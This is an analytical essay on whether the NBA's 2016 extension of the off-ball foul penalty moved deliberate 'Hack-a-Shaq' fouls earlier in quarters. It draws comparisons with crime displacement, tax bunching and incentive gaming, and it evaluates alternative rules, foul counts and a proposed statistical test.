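The other coach can also respond by taking the targeted player out of the game. Before 2016, there was no safe moment to bring the player back in the first three quarters. Now the coach can bench a poor shooter with five minutes left in a quarter and return him at the first stoppage after the two-minute mark. An opponent who starts hacking early may therefore get only one or two fouls out of it. The threat of fouling still changes who plays, though, and the opponent may be happy to have a dominant centre on the bench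 for three minutes.

### Policing in Jersey City

Researchers in other fields have measured what people do when a rule or a police operation covers only certain places or dates. In the twelve-minute model, fouls moved to the edge of the closed minutes only if the coach had been saving a limited number of fouls for those minutes, an earlier foul was still worth committing, fouls became more valuable closer to the boundary, and the coach knew where the boundary was.

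Crime is the best-studied case. Police departments often concentrate on hot spots, small areas with a large share of a city's crime, and critics have long objected that offenders will just move to the next street. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) examined this objection in Jersey City, New Jersey. Earlier studies had usually treated displacement as a side question. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) call the Jersey City experiment the first they know of to make displacement the main outcome.

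They chose one area with concentrated prostitution and another with concentrated drug dealing and violence. They marked out two rings of streets around each area, one next to it and one further away. They avoided places where crime in the surrounding streets was already so high that an increase would be hard to see. They also looked for crimes that people commit for money, which should have made displacement more likely, because they assumed that offenders who needed an income would feel pressure to carry on elsewhere.

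Police then cracked down on the target areas. In the drug area, nine narcotics officers worked where two had worked before, and prosecutors fast-tracked the cases of 21 repeat violent offenders. In the prostitution area, two full-time officers made arrests, female officers ran undercover operations against clients, and the city fenced off a wooded lot. The surrounding streets got no extra policing, and officers who made an arrest there had to justify it. Before, during and after the operation, twelve trained observers recorded what they saw on single blocks in about 6,100 sessions of 20 minutes each.

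In the first month, prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%, from about three observed events per session to one. Drug activity in the other target area fell by 55%. After adjustment for citywide trends, prostitution in the surrounding streets fell by 38% to 64%, depending on the ring and the period. Drug activity there fell by 33% to 80%, but it was low to begin with, and none of those drops was statistically significant. Criminologists call a nearby fall like this a diffusion of benefits, which goes beyond shrinkage because the behaviour declines even where nobody tried to stop it.

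The study has no comparison areas, so it uses an adjustment for citywide trends, based on calls to the police, in place of a control group. Two sites in one city are also limited evidence, although Weisburd and colleagues report that earlier studies, too, found that nearby crime fell more often than it rose.

Their interviews help explain why so few people moved. Only three of the sex workers and six of the drug offenders they interviewed after arrest said they had changed location. Most lived near where they worked and relied on people they knew there. Drug dealers feared violence if they set up on someone else's territory. In the model's terms, the next-best place wasn't worth moving to for most of them. Offenders also didn't know where the operation ended or how long it would last, so they could reasonably expect police on the next block as well.

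A coach, by contrast, can see the exact second the penalty begins, and fouling in the ninth minute doesn't take him into a rival's territory. The police also removed people from the streets who might otherwise have offended nearby, whereas the NBA's rule leaves every coach free to foul earlier. The comparison supports the general claim that stopping an activity in one place needn't push it into the next, but it gives no reason to expect fewer fouls before the two-minute mark.

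Some offenders adapted without moving. Sex workers arranged meetings with clients in advance to stay off the street. The observers counted what they could see from the pavement, so they would have missed those meetings, just as a count of off-ball fouls misses fouls on the ball handler.

### Tax thresholds and deadlines

Tax economists find that people's incomes cluster just below thresholds in the tax schedule. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the methods for measuring this. A tax schedule has a kink where the rate on additional income changes, and a notch where the total bill jumps. If the tax rate rises from 20% to 40% at €50,000, a person who earns one euro more keeps 60 cents of it instead of 80. If crossing €50,000 triggers a charge of €1,000, that extra euro leaves the person almost €1,000 worse off. The two-minute mark resembles a notch, since the value of fouling a bad shooter drops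 by about 1.1 points from one second to the next.

To measure bunching, researchers compare the number of taxpayers just below a threshold with the number they would expect if incomes followed a smooth curve. *A Data-Driven Procedure to Determine the Bunching Window* (Dekker, Strohmaier and Bosch, 2016) did this for the Netherlands and found clear bunching at the thresholds. But the overall response was tiny, with an estimated elasticity of 0.023 at the upper threshold. This means that if people could keep 10% more of each additional euro, their taxable income would rise by about 0.23%. The response was much larger among women and the self-employed.

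Taxpayers meet all the model's conditions. Each has one income figure a year, the threshold is public, an income just below it is the closest substitute for one just above, and some taxpayers can easily make the adjustment. Even so, the Dutch result shows that a visible cluster can come from a small change in behaviour. Likewise, a large number of fouls between three and two minutes from the end of a quarter would be weak evidence of how many the rule had moved.

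Deadlines produce larger effects, because people can often shift a date more easily than an income. Sales staff and executives commonly earn bonuses that depend on their company's results for the financial year. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Non-Linear Incentive Contracts*, used US data from 1985 to 1992 to compare manufacturers whose financial years end at different times, separating the effect of the deadline from that of the season. Sales were higher at the end of a firm's financial year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. The dip is consistent with staff bringing orders forward, although they may also have worked harder before the deadline and eased off after it.

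Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, estimated the cost of this kind of timing at a large software company. Its commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter, so the same deal could earn the salesperson much more in one quarter than in the next. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), the data covered 412 salespeople over seven years, with deals averaging about $350,000. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount the customer got for signing when it suited the salesperson. The company, not the salesperson, paid for these discounts, which cost it 6–8% of its revenue.

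A government job-training programme shows even more clearly how people manipulate dates. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke summarise their 2004 study of training agencies under the US Job Training Partnership Act. Agencies could win extra funding if enough of their trainees had jobs when they formally left the programme. Agencies could wait up to 90 days after the training ended to record the result, so they signed off employed trainees at once and held back the unemployed ones in case they found work. This raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% without improving the training.

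At the end of June, when the programme year closed, each agency also had to decide what to do with the unemployed trainees it was still holding back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 60% and an agency has signed off 100 people and is holding back 20. If 66 of the 100 have jobs, it can sign off 10 of the unemployed and still meet the target, because 66/110 is 60%. It leaves the other 10 for next year. If 75 have jobs, it can sign off all 20 and stay above the target. If only 55 have jobs, it has already missed this year's award, so it signs off all 20 to keep them from counting against it next year. Courty and Marschke found that agencies signed off unemployed trainees soonest when they were far above or far below the target.

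Because of this manipulation, agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained that month gained less in later earnings. In the early 1990s, the Department of Labor switched to measuring employment three months after trainees left the programme, because it was concerned that agencies relied on quick job placement instead of intensive training. The switch appears to have encouraged agencies to offer more intensive training, but Courty and Marschke also found signs that staff used quick fixes, such as transport allowances, to keep people in work until the new measurement date.

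The table sets these cases beside a coach who fouls to lower the other team's scoring:

| Who is gaming | Limited number of uses? | Next-best option worth its cost? | Value rises towards the boundary? | Boundary known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders in Jersey City | Yes, one place at a time | Rarely | Probably, since most live nearby | No |
| Dutch taxpayers | Yes, one income a year | For some | Yes | Yes |
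| Software salespeople | Yes, each deal closes once | Yes, the company pays | Yes, small shifts are easier | Yes |
| Training agencies | Yes, one result per trainee | Yes | Yes, waiting gives time to find work | Yes |
| NBA coaches | Only if short of fouls | For the worst shooters | Mainly through the bonus | Yes |

The coach and the salesperson differ most in the first column. A salesperson who closes a deal in March can't close it again in April, so changing the value of those dates changes when the salesperson closes it. A coach with spare substitutes doesn't have to choose one minute over another.

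## The view that the time limit itself is the mistake

Steve Kerr, the coach of the Golden State Warriors, called Hack-a-Shaq the "stupidest rule in the league" during the 2016 playoffs, after his team and Portland had used the tactic against each other. Yardbarker also quotes Gregg Popovich, who said in 2014 that he hated using the strategy and would support "an equitable way to get rid of it". Kevin Pelton, who found that hacking Jordan worked, also thought the league should ideally end deliberate fouling as a strategy.

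These critics object to the foul whenever it happens. Kiki VanDeWeghe of the league office gave the reason: "Free throws are to compensate and deter fouls, not to encourage them." On that principle, the two-minute limit is hard to justify. A defence that grabs a 40.8% shooter away from the ball loses 0.85 points with 1:59 left in a quarter but gains 0.26 points with 2:01 left, even though the attacking team has suffered the same foul.

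A league could remove this difference in several ways. The table shows what a defence in the bonus gains or loses by fouling off the ball under each rule. It uses the same assumptions as before: a normal possession is worth 1.16 points, rebounding is average, and the best free-throw shooter makes 85%.

| Rule | Fouling a 20% shooter | Fouling a 40.8% shooter | Fouling an 80% shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
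| Ordinary foul in the bonus | +0.65 | +0.26 | −0.47 |
| Two-minute penalty, applied all game | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Right to decline the free throws | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Two free throws for the fouled player, plus the ball | −0.40 | −0.82 | −1.60 |

### The two-minute penalty all game

Ding, writing for Bleacher Report, called extending the late-game penalty to the whole game the "easy solution", because a team that never gets the ball back has little reason to foul. The arithmetic supports this, since the defence would lose 0.85 points on every off-ball foul and could not reduce that loss by fouling at a different time.

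Teams could still change the kind of foul. According to The Jordan Times, the commentator Reggie Miller predicted that if the league acted against grabbing players away from the ball, clever teams would find other ways to send poor shooters to the free-throw line. The simplest way is to foul a poor shooter when he has the ball. In *Looking good!*, a column on the 2016 changes, Eddy welcomed them partly because defenders would still have "plenty of opportunities" to do this. The attacking team can respond by not passing to the poor shooter, but it then has only four useful players in attack.

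A subtler method is to foul during a screen, when an attacking player stands in a defender's path to free a teammate. Big centres like Drummond set screens constantly. A player screening for the ball handler is arguably involved in the play, so a defender who holds him while fighting past may be called for only an ordinary foul.

The all-game penalty would also affect teams that weren't hacking anyone. Outside the bonus, a defender who accidentally tangles with a player away from the ball gives the other team no free throws. Under the all-game penalty, that contact would be worth about 0.85 points to the other team from the first minute, so attacking players would gain more by pretending to be fouled. The NBA already punishes this, known as flopping, with a technical foul, which gives the other team a free throw. But theScore's *Flopping, challenge rules changed by NBA's Board of Governors*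 reports that the offence is an act that "reasonably appears to be intended" to win a foul call, so the referee has to judge what the player was trying to do. A stricter rule on off-ball fouls would make referees make that judgement more often.

### The right to decline free throws

Tom Ziller, a writer for SB Nation, proposed letting the fouled team choose. According to FanSided, after any non-shooting foul in the bonus, the team could take its two free throws or restart with the ball. If it kept the ball, the shot clock would stay where it was, or go up to 14 seconds if it showed less. Rocky Mountain Collegian (2016) compares this to American football, where a team can decline a penalty that would hurt it. In The Jordan Times, an opponent of the idea pointed instead to baseball, where a strong hitter can't refuse an intentional walk, which sends him to first base without a chance to hit.

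The right to decline changes what the foul is worth by letting the fouled team choose between the free throws and a possession. With a 40.8% shooter, it would turn down free throws worth 0.90 points, counting rebounds, and keep a possession worth about 1.16. With an 80% shooter, it would take the free throws, as it does now. The defence can't come out ahead by picking the worst shooter, and nobody has to decide whether the foul was deliberate.

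FanSided expected Jordan, Howard and Drummond to benefit most. In 2015–16, Jordan's true shooting percentage, which measures scoring efficiency with free throws included, was 66.9 outside the bonus and 56.3 in it. FanSided also expected loose-ball fouls to replace some of the hacking. But under the rule it describes, the right to decline would cover those too, since they are non-shooting fouls. Fouling a poor shooter as he shoots would still work.

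Defences would also gain from fouling off the ball when the attack has an unusually good chance to score, even if the attack could decline the free throws. Suppose a defender has fallen over and the attack can now expect 1.5 points. If another defender grabs the poor shooter, the attack declines the free throws and restarts with a possession worth 1.16 points. The foul saves the defence 0.34 points, compared with 0.60 under the present rules.

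A bigger problem comes at the end of the game. Suppose a team leads by two points and has the ball with 20 seconds left. Its opponents must foul to stop the clock, and today they usually get the ball back after the free throws. With a right to decline the free throws, the leaders could keep the ball after each foul. Their opponents would need a steal or a bad pass to have any chance.

The league could avoid this by suspending the right to decline in the last two minutes of the game. That would be another time limit, but it needn't bring back Hack-a-Shaq, because the existing off-ball penalty already covers those minutes. A team would gain nothing by fouling a poor shooter off the ball, before or after the two-minute mark.

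### Leaving it to the referee

FIBA, the international federation, relies more on the referee's judgement. Its *Official Basketball Rules 2026* (2026), in force since October 1, defines a flagrant foul partly as contact that is "not a legitimate basketball play", whether or not the opponent has the ball. A defender who wraps his arms around a centre far from the play fits that description at any point in the game. The fouled player gets two free throws and his team keeps the ball. A player who commits two flagrant fouls must leave the game.

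A separate category, the disruptive foul, covers unnecessary contact meant to stop the clock at the end of a quarter when the defender isn't legitimately trying to play the ball. It would include the fouls Popovich used to get the last possession. The penalty is again two free throws and the ball, but without the risk of disqualification. FIBA doesn't specify how many seconds count as the end of a quarter.

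US college basketball has similar categories. The offence is a flagrant 1 foul in the men's rules, a category that absorbed the older "intentional foul" for stopping an easy breakaway score, and an unsportsmanlike foul in the women's rules. Both give the fouled team two free throws and the ball.

Under these rules the fouled player takes the free throws, so the penalty is weakest when the defence fouls the worst shooters. But fouling even a 20% shooter leaves the defence worse off, provided the referee calls the foul correctly.

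A team that wants to hack therefore has to disguise the foul. The referee must still call it, or there are no free throws, but must mistake it for an ordinary foul. A bump on a screen or a shove in a scramble for a rebound might work. Against a 40.8% shooter, the defence gains 0.26 points if the disguise works and loses 0.82 if it fails. The defence breaks even when referees see through the disguise 24% of the time, so they could miss three-quarters of disguised fouls and still leave the average hack with almost no gain.

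However, a harsh penalty may make referees reluctant to call the foul. Under US high-school rules, players used to receive a technical foul if they passed the ball in from out of bounds and then deliberately delayed their return to surprise the defence. The federation that writes those rules replaced the technical foul with a lesser penalty to encourage officials to enforce the rule more consistently (NFHS, 2025).

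The same trade-off applies to hacking. Suppose referees recognise 20% of disguised hacks when the penalty is two free throws and the ball. The defence then gains about 0.05 points per foul. If the league cuts the penalty to one free throw and the ball, and referees start applying it to 40% of these hacks, the defence loses about 0.01 points per foul. The lighter penalty deters slightly better because fewer hacks escape it. It would deter less if referees didn't apply it more often.

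FIBA made a related change in 2026, splitting the unsportsmanlike foul category so that tactical fouls no longer count towards disqualification. Two unsportsmanlike fouls used to disqualify a player, which FIBA (2026) describes as "overly strict". FIBA also tells referees to "judge only the action", which is difficult for a disruptive foul because its definition includes the aim of stopping the clock. The referee has to infer that aim from what the defender did.

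Stricter officiating of ordinary fouls can even help a team disguise a hack. Wolff (2026), in *Arbitrage*, reports that in 2026–27 NBA referees will more often penalise defenders who impede players without the ball. This protects attacking players from being held, but a defender who wants to send a poor shooter to the line may then need only a light bump, which looks much less deliberate than a bear hug.

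### Two later rules with time limits

Since 2016 the NBA has adopted one other foul rule with a two-minute limit and tested another. Both apply early and stop near the end, the reverse of the off-ball penalty.

In July 2022 the owners unanimously approved a heavier penalty for the transition take foul, which defenders commit to stop a fast break, an attack that reaches the basket before the defence can set up. According to Daily Mining Gazette (2022), the foul counts only if the defender makes no play on the ball. The defender must also commit it during a fast-break chance, or just after the ball changes hands and before the new attack can advance. theScore's *NBA approves heightened penalty for transition take fouls* explains that any attacking player on the court can take the single free throw, and his team keeps the ball. Fox Sports' *NBA says take-foul penalty will change at summer leagues*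 reported that the league had tried the same penalty at that month's summer leagues.

If a fast break is worth 1.4 points (an invented figure), a foul that stopped it outside the bonus used to save the defence about 0.24 points by turning it into a normal possession. Under the 2022 rule, the same foul loses the defence about 0.61 points. The penalty doesn't apply in the last two minutes of the fourth quarter or of any overtime, so a trailing team can still foul to stop the clock.

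This time limit gives teams little chance to move their fouls to another part of the game. A coach can choose when to have his players foul Drummond, but he can't delay a foul on a third-quarter fast break until the last minute of the game. Defenders are more likely to disguise the foul by swiping at the ball as they grab the player. Without counts of such fouls before and after 2022, we can't tell how many the penalty eliminated and how many defenders now disguise. Silver cautioned before the change that the league might still adjust the rule later.

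The newer experiment is the "one free throw" rule, which the NBA tested at its summer leagues in July 2026. A player who would normally shoot one, two or three free throws takes a single shot worth the same total. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the rule is meant to speed up play, and the G League, the NBA's development league, has used it since 2019–20. Normal free throws return for the last two minutes of the fourth quarter and for overtime.

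FanSided's *The dumb new rule at NBA Summer League* (2026) warned that teams in the bonus would target poor shooters early in games, hoping for one miss and to get the ball back quickly. But the rule doesn't change the average number of points a foul gives up. A player who makes a share *p* of his free throws averages 2*p* points from either two one-point shots or one two-point shot. The chance of missing the last shot is also the same, so the attacking team gets as many chances to rebound.

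But the variance doubles from 2*p*(1 − *p*) to 4*p*(1 − *p*). For a 40.8% shooter, it rises from 0.48 to 0.97. The chance that a hack gives up no points at the line rises from 35% to 59%, and the chance that it gives up two rises from 17% to 41%.

This weakens Skinner's argument for hacking when ahead, which depended on free throws being more predictable than normal play. A two-point attempt that goes in half the time has a variance of 1.00, almost the same as the single free throw. A leading team would still give up fewer points by fouling a very bad shooter, but would no longer make the game much more predictable. Hacking would become somewhat more attractive to a trailing team, which benefits from wider swings.

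FanSided also warned that players would look for contact on three-point shots. The change would triple the variance on these fouls, but an 80% shooter averages 2.4 points under either system. That is about twice the value of a normal possession, so players already have plenty of reason to seek these fouls.

A time limit is easier to exploit when it creates a larger difference in the value of a foul. The switch back to normal free throws should not cause many fouls to cluster near the two-minute mark, because the average value of a foul is the same before and after the mark. A trailing team that wants more variance might prefer to foul slightly earlier, but it wouldn't face a jump of 1.1 points like the one the off-ball penalty creates.

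The league appears not to have adopted the one-shot rule for 2026–27. Wolff's summary of the season's changes, published on September 30, lists no change to free throws. Sports Illustrated's *The NBA’s First Preseason Game Showed Off One Key Rule Change* (2026) describes referees enforcing a different priority, stopping attacking players from pushing defenders away with their free arm. The NBA may still adopt the rule, since the coaches' challenge and the take-foul penalty both began in the G League or Summer League.

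### Precise rules and broad standards

With a precise rule, everyone knows in advance what the penalty for an act will be. Coaches and referees can all read the clock, so they don't argue about whether the rule applies. But a coach who wants to hack can also use the clock, and foul with 2:01 left, before the rule takes effect. A broad standard, such as FIBA's "not a legitimate basketball play", has no cutoff to exploit. Its weakness is that the outcome depends on what the referee believes, which a player can try to influence.

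Attackers also exploit unclear definitions. FIBA's 2026 changes include a longer and more exact definition of when a player is shooting, because players were increasingly "manipulating situations" to win shooting fouls. In the same year, FIBA relied on judgement to deal with defenders who stop play and on more detailed rules to deal with attackers who invite contact. It also kept its own two-minute limit. If a player is fouled before a throw-in in the last two minutes of the fourth quarter or overtime, he gets one free throw and his team keeps the ball.

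The NBA's 2016 clause on inbounds passes shows that a rule can be precise without a time limit, although it punishes accidental contact as heavily as deliberate fouls. That is tolerable for the few seconds before an inbounds pass, but would be much harder to accept for all off-ball contact over 48 minutes.

The best reason for keeping a time limit on the off-ball penalty is that it confines a severe penalty, and any mistakes referees make in applying it, to a small part of the game. Some defenders of Hack-a-Shaq go further and see nothing to fix. Uproxx argued that free throws are part of basketball and asked how else the league would penalise fouls: "Just award possession?" Ziller's proposal comes close to doing that, but only when the fouled team prefers the ball.

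The time limit is also enough to deal with fouls meant to gain the last possession of a quarter, since those fouls have no use earlier. The clock hardly matters to a team that fouls Drummond because he misses free throws. A right to decline the free throws would remove the reason for that foul without increasing the penalty for accidental contact by players defending good shooters.

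## What the foul counts show

To find out whether teams moved their deliberate fouls after the July 2016 rule change, we need to know when in the quarter they fouled before and after it. FanSided's *Is this the end of Hack-a-Shaq?*, published the week of the owners' vote, has a good count for the season before the change, 2015–16. It uses play-by-play records, which log every foul with the time on the clock, and counts the fouls that scorers labelled as intentional, as away from the play, or as "personal takes", their usual label for fouls meant to stop play.

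### Fouling before the rule change

| Part of the game, 2015–16 | Minutes per game | Fouls in the season | Fouls per minute of game clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters one to three, last two minutes | 6 | 256 | 42.7 |
| Quarters one to three, earlier | 30 | 368 | 12.3 |
| Fourth quarter, before the last two minutes | 10 | 315 | 31.5 |

The first row covers the minutes that the league brought under the rule in 2016. Before then, when no part of these quarters carried a special penalty, those minutes already had about 3.5 times as many fouls per minute as the rest of the quarter. Fouls near the end of a quarter therefore don't prove that fouling moved there from elsewhere. The count also combines the first ten minutes of each quarter, so it doesn't show how many fouls were already clustered just before the two-minute mark because of the bonus.

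The bonus could explain the whole pattern. Teams spent 28,311 minutes of that season attacking in the bonus, including 14,919 (53%) before the two-minute mark. The last two minutes are a sixth of a quarter but accounted for nearly half of the bonus time. Of the 624 fouls in the first three quarters, 59% came before the mark, so teams fouled at least as often per bonus minute before the mark as after it.

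This comparison is rough because the bonus figures cover all periods and some of the earlier fouls stopped fast breaks before the bonus began. But if teams had committed most of the fouls to get the last possession, we would expect more fouls per bonus minute at the end of the quarter, and the count shows no sign of that.

The same figures show that displaced fouls had limited room to move. Teams reached the bonus in 83% of quarters, but they reached it with more than two minutes left in only 50% of quarters, and in only 32% of first quarters. When they did, the unpenalised time before the two-minute mark averaged about three minutes, so most relocated fouls would have come close to that mark anyway.

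In the 2015–16 data, the fourth quarter comes closest to showing relocation. The penalty already applied in its last two minutes, and teams fouled 2.6 times as often per minute in its first ten minutes as in the same part of the other quarters. According to Fox Sports' *Iverson, Shaq, Yao, and penalty time since 1998* (2017), about a third of fourth-quarter possessions were in the bonus, against 16% in the first quarter and 27% in the second and third. This difference accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Trailing teams also foul in the fourth quarter to save time. Either that or relocation could account for the rest, and one season's figures aren't enough to separate the two.

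### Where the 45% came from

If the two-minute extension had eliminated all 256 fouls in the newly covered minutes and changed nothing else, the total of 939 would have fallen by 27%. Excluding the fourth quarter, where the time limit didn't change, fouls would have fallen by 41%, compared with the 45% Silver forecast.

One reason for the gap is that Silver was talking about all the rule changes together. In ASAP Sports' transcript of his press conference, *National Basketball Association Media Conference* (2016), he attributes the reduction to "the rule changes we put in place". The clauses on inbounds fouls and on jumping on players' backs apply all game, so they could also prevent fouls in the fourth quarter and early in the other three.

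The league also used a narrower definition. Prince (2016), in *Adam Silver*, reports VanDeWeghe's figure of more than 420 deliberate off-ball fouls in 2015–16, less than half of FanSided's 939. Most of the difference probably comes from the "personal take" label. Scorers give it to hacks, late-game fouls that stop the clock and fouls that stop a fast break, as FanSided explained that April. Personal take fouls averaged 1.34 per game in 2015–16, twice the rate of five years earlier, and DeAndre Jordan drew 134 of them.

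Even on the league's own figures, it is hard to get a 45% cut in deliberate fouls from the two-minute extension alone. VanDeWeghe said that half of these fouls came in the first three quarters, which would be about 210. A 45% cut means about 189 fewer fouls, so the extension could achieve it alone only if 90% of the fouls in those three quarters came in the last two minutes of each quarter. In FanSided's broader count, the share was 41%, which would cut the league's total by only about 20%. Either the league expected the other two clauses to prevent many fouls, or the fouls in its narrower category were far more concentrated at the ends of quarters. Silver's remark about teams fouling for an extra possession at the ends of quarters somewhat supports the second explanation.

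The forecast also seems to assume that no fouls would move to earlier minutes. When asked how the data supported it, Silver said the league knew exactly when teams used the strategy. With that data, the league can count the fouls in situations the new rules cover, but it can't determine what coaches will do instead. The 27% figure depends on the same assumption. If a third of the 256 fouls had moved to earlier minutes, the cut would have been 18%. Silver acknowledged that it was "extraordinarily difficult to predict coaches' and players' behavior".

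Counts of hack fouls for the same season can differ by as much as the effect of a modest rule change. For 2014–15, RealGM lists 164, the league lists 179, and Pelton counted 222 for ESPN. Someone who used RealGM's count for one season and Pelton's for the next would see a 35% rise even if the number of fouls had stayed the same.

### After the rule change

We found no count of hack fouls by time left in the quarter for 2016–17 or any later season, so we can't say whether fouling rose, fell or stayed the same in the minutes the rule doesn't cover. Silver held another press conference on July 12, 2017, a year after the vote. The transcript, ASAP Sports' *National Basketball Association Media Conference* (2017), doesn't mention deliberate fouls or the 45% forecast.

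Silver said that games had shortened over the previous few years, from about 2 hours 23 minutes to 2 hours 15. The decline in hacking can't explain much of that. If three hacks add 11 minutes, each adds about 3.7, so eliminating all 420 hacks in a regular season of 1,230 games would have saved a little over a minute per game.

The early evidence on the new rule comes from free throws. A third of the way into the 2016–17 season, RotoWire's *Numbers Game* found that Jordan, Howard and Drummond were averaging 4.9 free throws per game, a third fewer than the 7.3 they averaged the season before. Two months into the season, Yardbarker described the drop for the same three players as slight. It also found that their free throws were spread more evenly over the four quarters, with no big jump in the fourth.

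A fall of a third is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all the fouls moved, because relocated fouls still produce free throws. But free throws also come from ordinary shooting fouls, so the number also depends on how often a player gets the ball near the basket. RotoWire noted that other poor shooters, such as Hassan Whiteside, were taking more free throws than before, mostly because their teams used them more on offense.

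The two-minute extension doesn't easily explain the more even spread. It affected only the first three quarters, so by itself it should have increased the fourth quarter's share. If the fourth-quarter jump disappeared, something else was probably responsible, perhaps the inbounds clause or coaches deciding that the strategy wasn't worth it.

Hacking was also changing quickly before the league acted. ABC7 News reported in June 2016 that league research had found a 16-fold increase in five years. The growth slowed during the 2015–16 season. Prince reports that teams were hacking at four times the previous season's rate at the All-Star break in February, but at two and a half times by the end of the season. Silver saw "almost a faddish quality" in such techniques. Hacking could therefore have declined in 2016–17 without any new rule, or the rule could have prevented a further rise.

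The foul total also depended on very few people. During the 2015 playoffs, Silver said that two teams accounted for 90% of the hacking, according to theScore. An injury to one centre, or one early playoff exit, could change the total more than the rule did.

The Ringer's *Take That! The NBA Is Speeding Up, Thanks to a New Rule* (2022) cites a count by Pelton of 0.32 take fouls per game in 2017–18, excluding the ends of games. Comparing this with FanSided's 939 fouls in 2015–16, or 0.76 per game, doesn't show that hacking fell by more than half, because The Ringer's figure is for fouls that stop fast breaks, whereas FanSided's includes hacks. The take-foul rate had risen to 1.4 per game by 2021–22 because more defenders were stopping fast breaks, not because Hack-a-Shaq had returned.

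The same article does help to judge the 2022 penalty for transition take fouls. In the first three weeks under that rule, take fouls fell from 1.4 to 0.33 per game. This count would miss any fouls that defenders disguised as attempts to steal the ball. However, teams scored 14.4 fast-break points per game, up from an average of 13.1 at the same stage of the previous ten seasons. That rise would be hard to explain if defenders had stopped just as many breaks with disguised fouls. Nobody seems to have similarly checked how offenses fared in the minutes covered by the 2016 rule.

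### The fouls on Mitchell Robinson

Teams still hack in the unpenalised minutes, though individual games can't show how often. In the 2017 playoffs, the first under the new rule, Houston hacked Oklahoma City's André Roberson, who made 3 of 21 free throws in the series. In recent seasons the main target has been Mitchell Robinson, then with the New York Knicks.

Sports Illustrated's *Knicks Crowd Had Sweet Gesture for Mitchell Robinson* reports that Detroit deliberately fouled Robinson in the first round of the 2025 playoffs and Boston did the same in the second. Associated Press (2025) reported that he missed his first five free throws in Game 3 against Boston. He finished 4 for 12, and Boston kept fouling him while holding a lead that reached 31 points.

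This case comes closest to boundary concentration, because Boston fouled him before the two-minute mark of every period. But those fouls could have come at any time in the first ten minutes of a quarter. Boundary concentration would require them to cluster in the last of those minutes more than they would have without the rule. What we know fits persistence just as well.

Boston's motive also gave it reason to foul well before the two-minute mark. Yardbarker's *Celtics' Mitchell Robinson strategy blows up in their face* reports that in Game 2 the Celtics' coach, Joe Mazzulla, had Robinson fouled in the second half to make the Knicks bench him. The Knicks outscored Boston by 19 points while Robinson was on the floor. A coach who wants an opponent benched gains more by starting early, since the player then misses more of the game. EssentiallySports reported that Boston fouled Robinson in the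 first quarter of a game in December 2025, and that he missed three of four free throws and went to the bench.

San Antonio also started early in Game 2 of the 2026 Finals, fouling Robinson three times in the first quarter. Sports Illustrated's *Spurs Use Hack-a-Mitch Strategy to Limit Knicks Offense* (2026) reports that he had made 13 of 44 free throws (29.5%) in the playoffs before that game. In the regular season he had made 40.8%, the same rate as Drummond, Howard and Jordan in the league's 2016 figures. With average rebounding, fouling a 29.5% shooter gives up about 0.68 points, 0.48 fewer than a normal possession. Robinson made three of his six free throws that quarter, so San Antonio gave up an average of one point per foul, not counting any points after rebounds.

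These first-quarter fouls are consistent with persistence. In 2016, FanSided predicted that first quarters at least "should be hack free", because teams reach the bonus late in them and starting centres are usually resting by then. The prediction failed in both games. But neither report gives clock times, so neither game supports boundary concentration.

The 2026–27 season has added little evidence so far, and it favors neither persistence nor boundary concentration. Robinson now plays for Boston, and Sports Illustrated's *Mitchell Robinson Says He Made Joe Mazzulla Apologize For Intentionally Fouling Him* (2026) describes him joking about his new coach's past use of the tactic. Daily Knicks' *Knicks taking the high road with popular Hack-a-Mitch strategy* (2026) reports that the Knicks don't plan to use it against him. If opponents foul him intentionally less often this season, the transfer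 may be the reason, since Boston can no longer foul him.

### A test that would decide it

The play-by-play records contain most of the data needed for a proper test. A researcher could divide each quarter into 48 bins of 15 seconds and count the fouls on poor free-throw shooters in each bin, over several seasons before and after the 2016 change. That change extended the rule to the last eight bins of each of the first three quarters. The researcher should choose the poor shooters by their free-throw percentage in the previous season, so that a good or bad run during the hacking doesn't affect who is included.

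The count should include all non-shooting fouls on these players, since the scorers' labels are unreliable. Each possible result of the rule would then leave a different pattern:

| Outcome | What the bins would show after 2016 |
|---|---|
| Persistence | The foul rate before the two-minute mark stays the same |
| Relocation | The rate before the mark rises because of the rule |
| Boundary concentration | The extra fouls gather in the last few bins before the mark |
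| Substitution | Other kinds of foul on poor shooters rise after the mark |
| Shrinkage | Total hacking falls by more than the general trend |

To find substitution, someone would also have to watch video of the fouls after the two-minute mark, because the records don't reliably show who had the ball.

Raw foul counts aren't enough to show whether hacking has declined, because a team can hack a player only when he is on the court, and usually does so only in the bonus. In an invented example, a centre plays 200 minutes of a season with his team in the bonus before the two-minute mark, and opponents hack him 20 times. After the rule change, his coach plays him for only 100 such minutes, and opponents hack him 15 times. The count falls by a quarter, but the rate rises from 10 to 15 hacks per 100 minutes.

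This adjustment is especially important because starting centres often rest at the end of the first and third quarters and return midway through the second and fourth. The amount of bonus time also changes, falling from about 14 minutes per game in 2000 to 11 in 2015–16, according to Fox Sports.

However, both adjustments can hide part of the effect, because the rule itself may affect when a coach rests his centre and how soon a defence reaches the bonus. So the researcher should report the unadjusted counts and the changes in playing time and bonus time alongside the adjusted rate.

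The fourth quarter would help separate the rule's effect from the general trend, because the penalty applied in its last two minutes both before and after 2016. If fouling early in the quarter rose by 30% in all four quarters, a general fashion for hacking would be the more likely cause. A rise in only the first three quarters would be much better evidence that the rule moved fouls earlier. The comparison isn't perfect, since a coach might respond to the rule by saving a third-quarter foul for the fourth.

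One season would be enough to detect a large move but not a small one. With 368 fouls expected in the open minutes of the first three quarters, two seasons would typically differ by about 27 fouls by chance if the fouls were independent. The rule would have to add about 55 fouls, more than a fifth of the 256 at stake, for its effect to be clear. But hacks aren't independent. They come in bursts, like Houston's 12 on Drummond at the start of one quarter, so the actual threshold is higher, and several seasons of data would be better.

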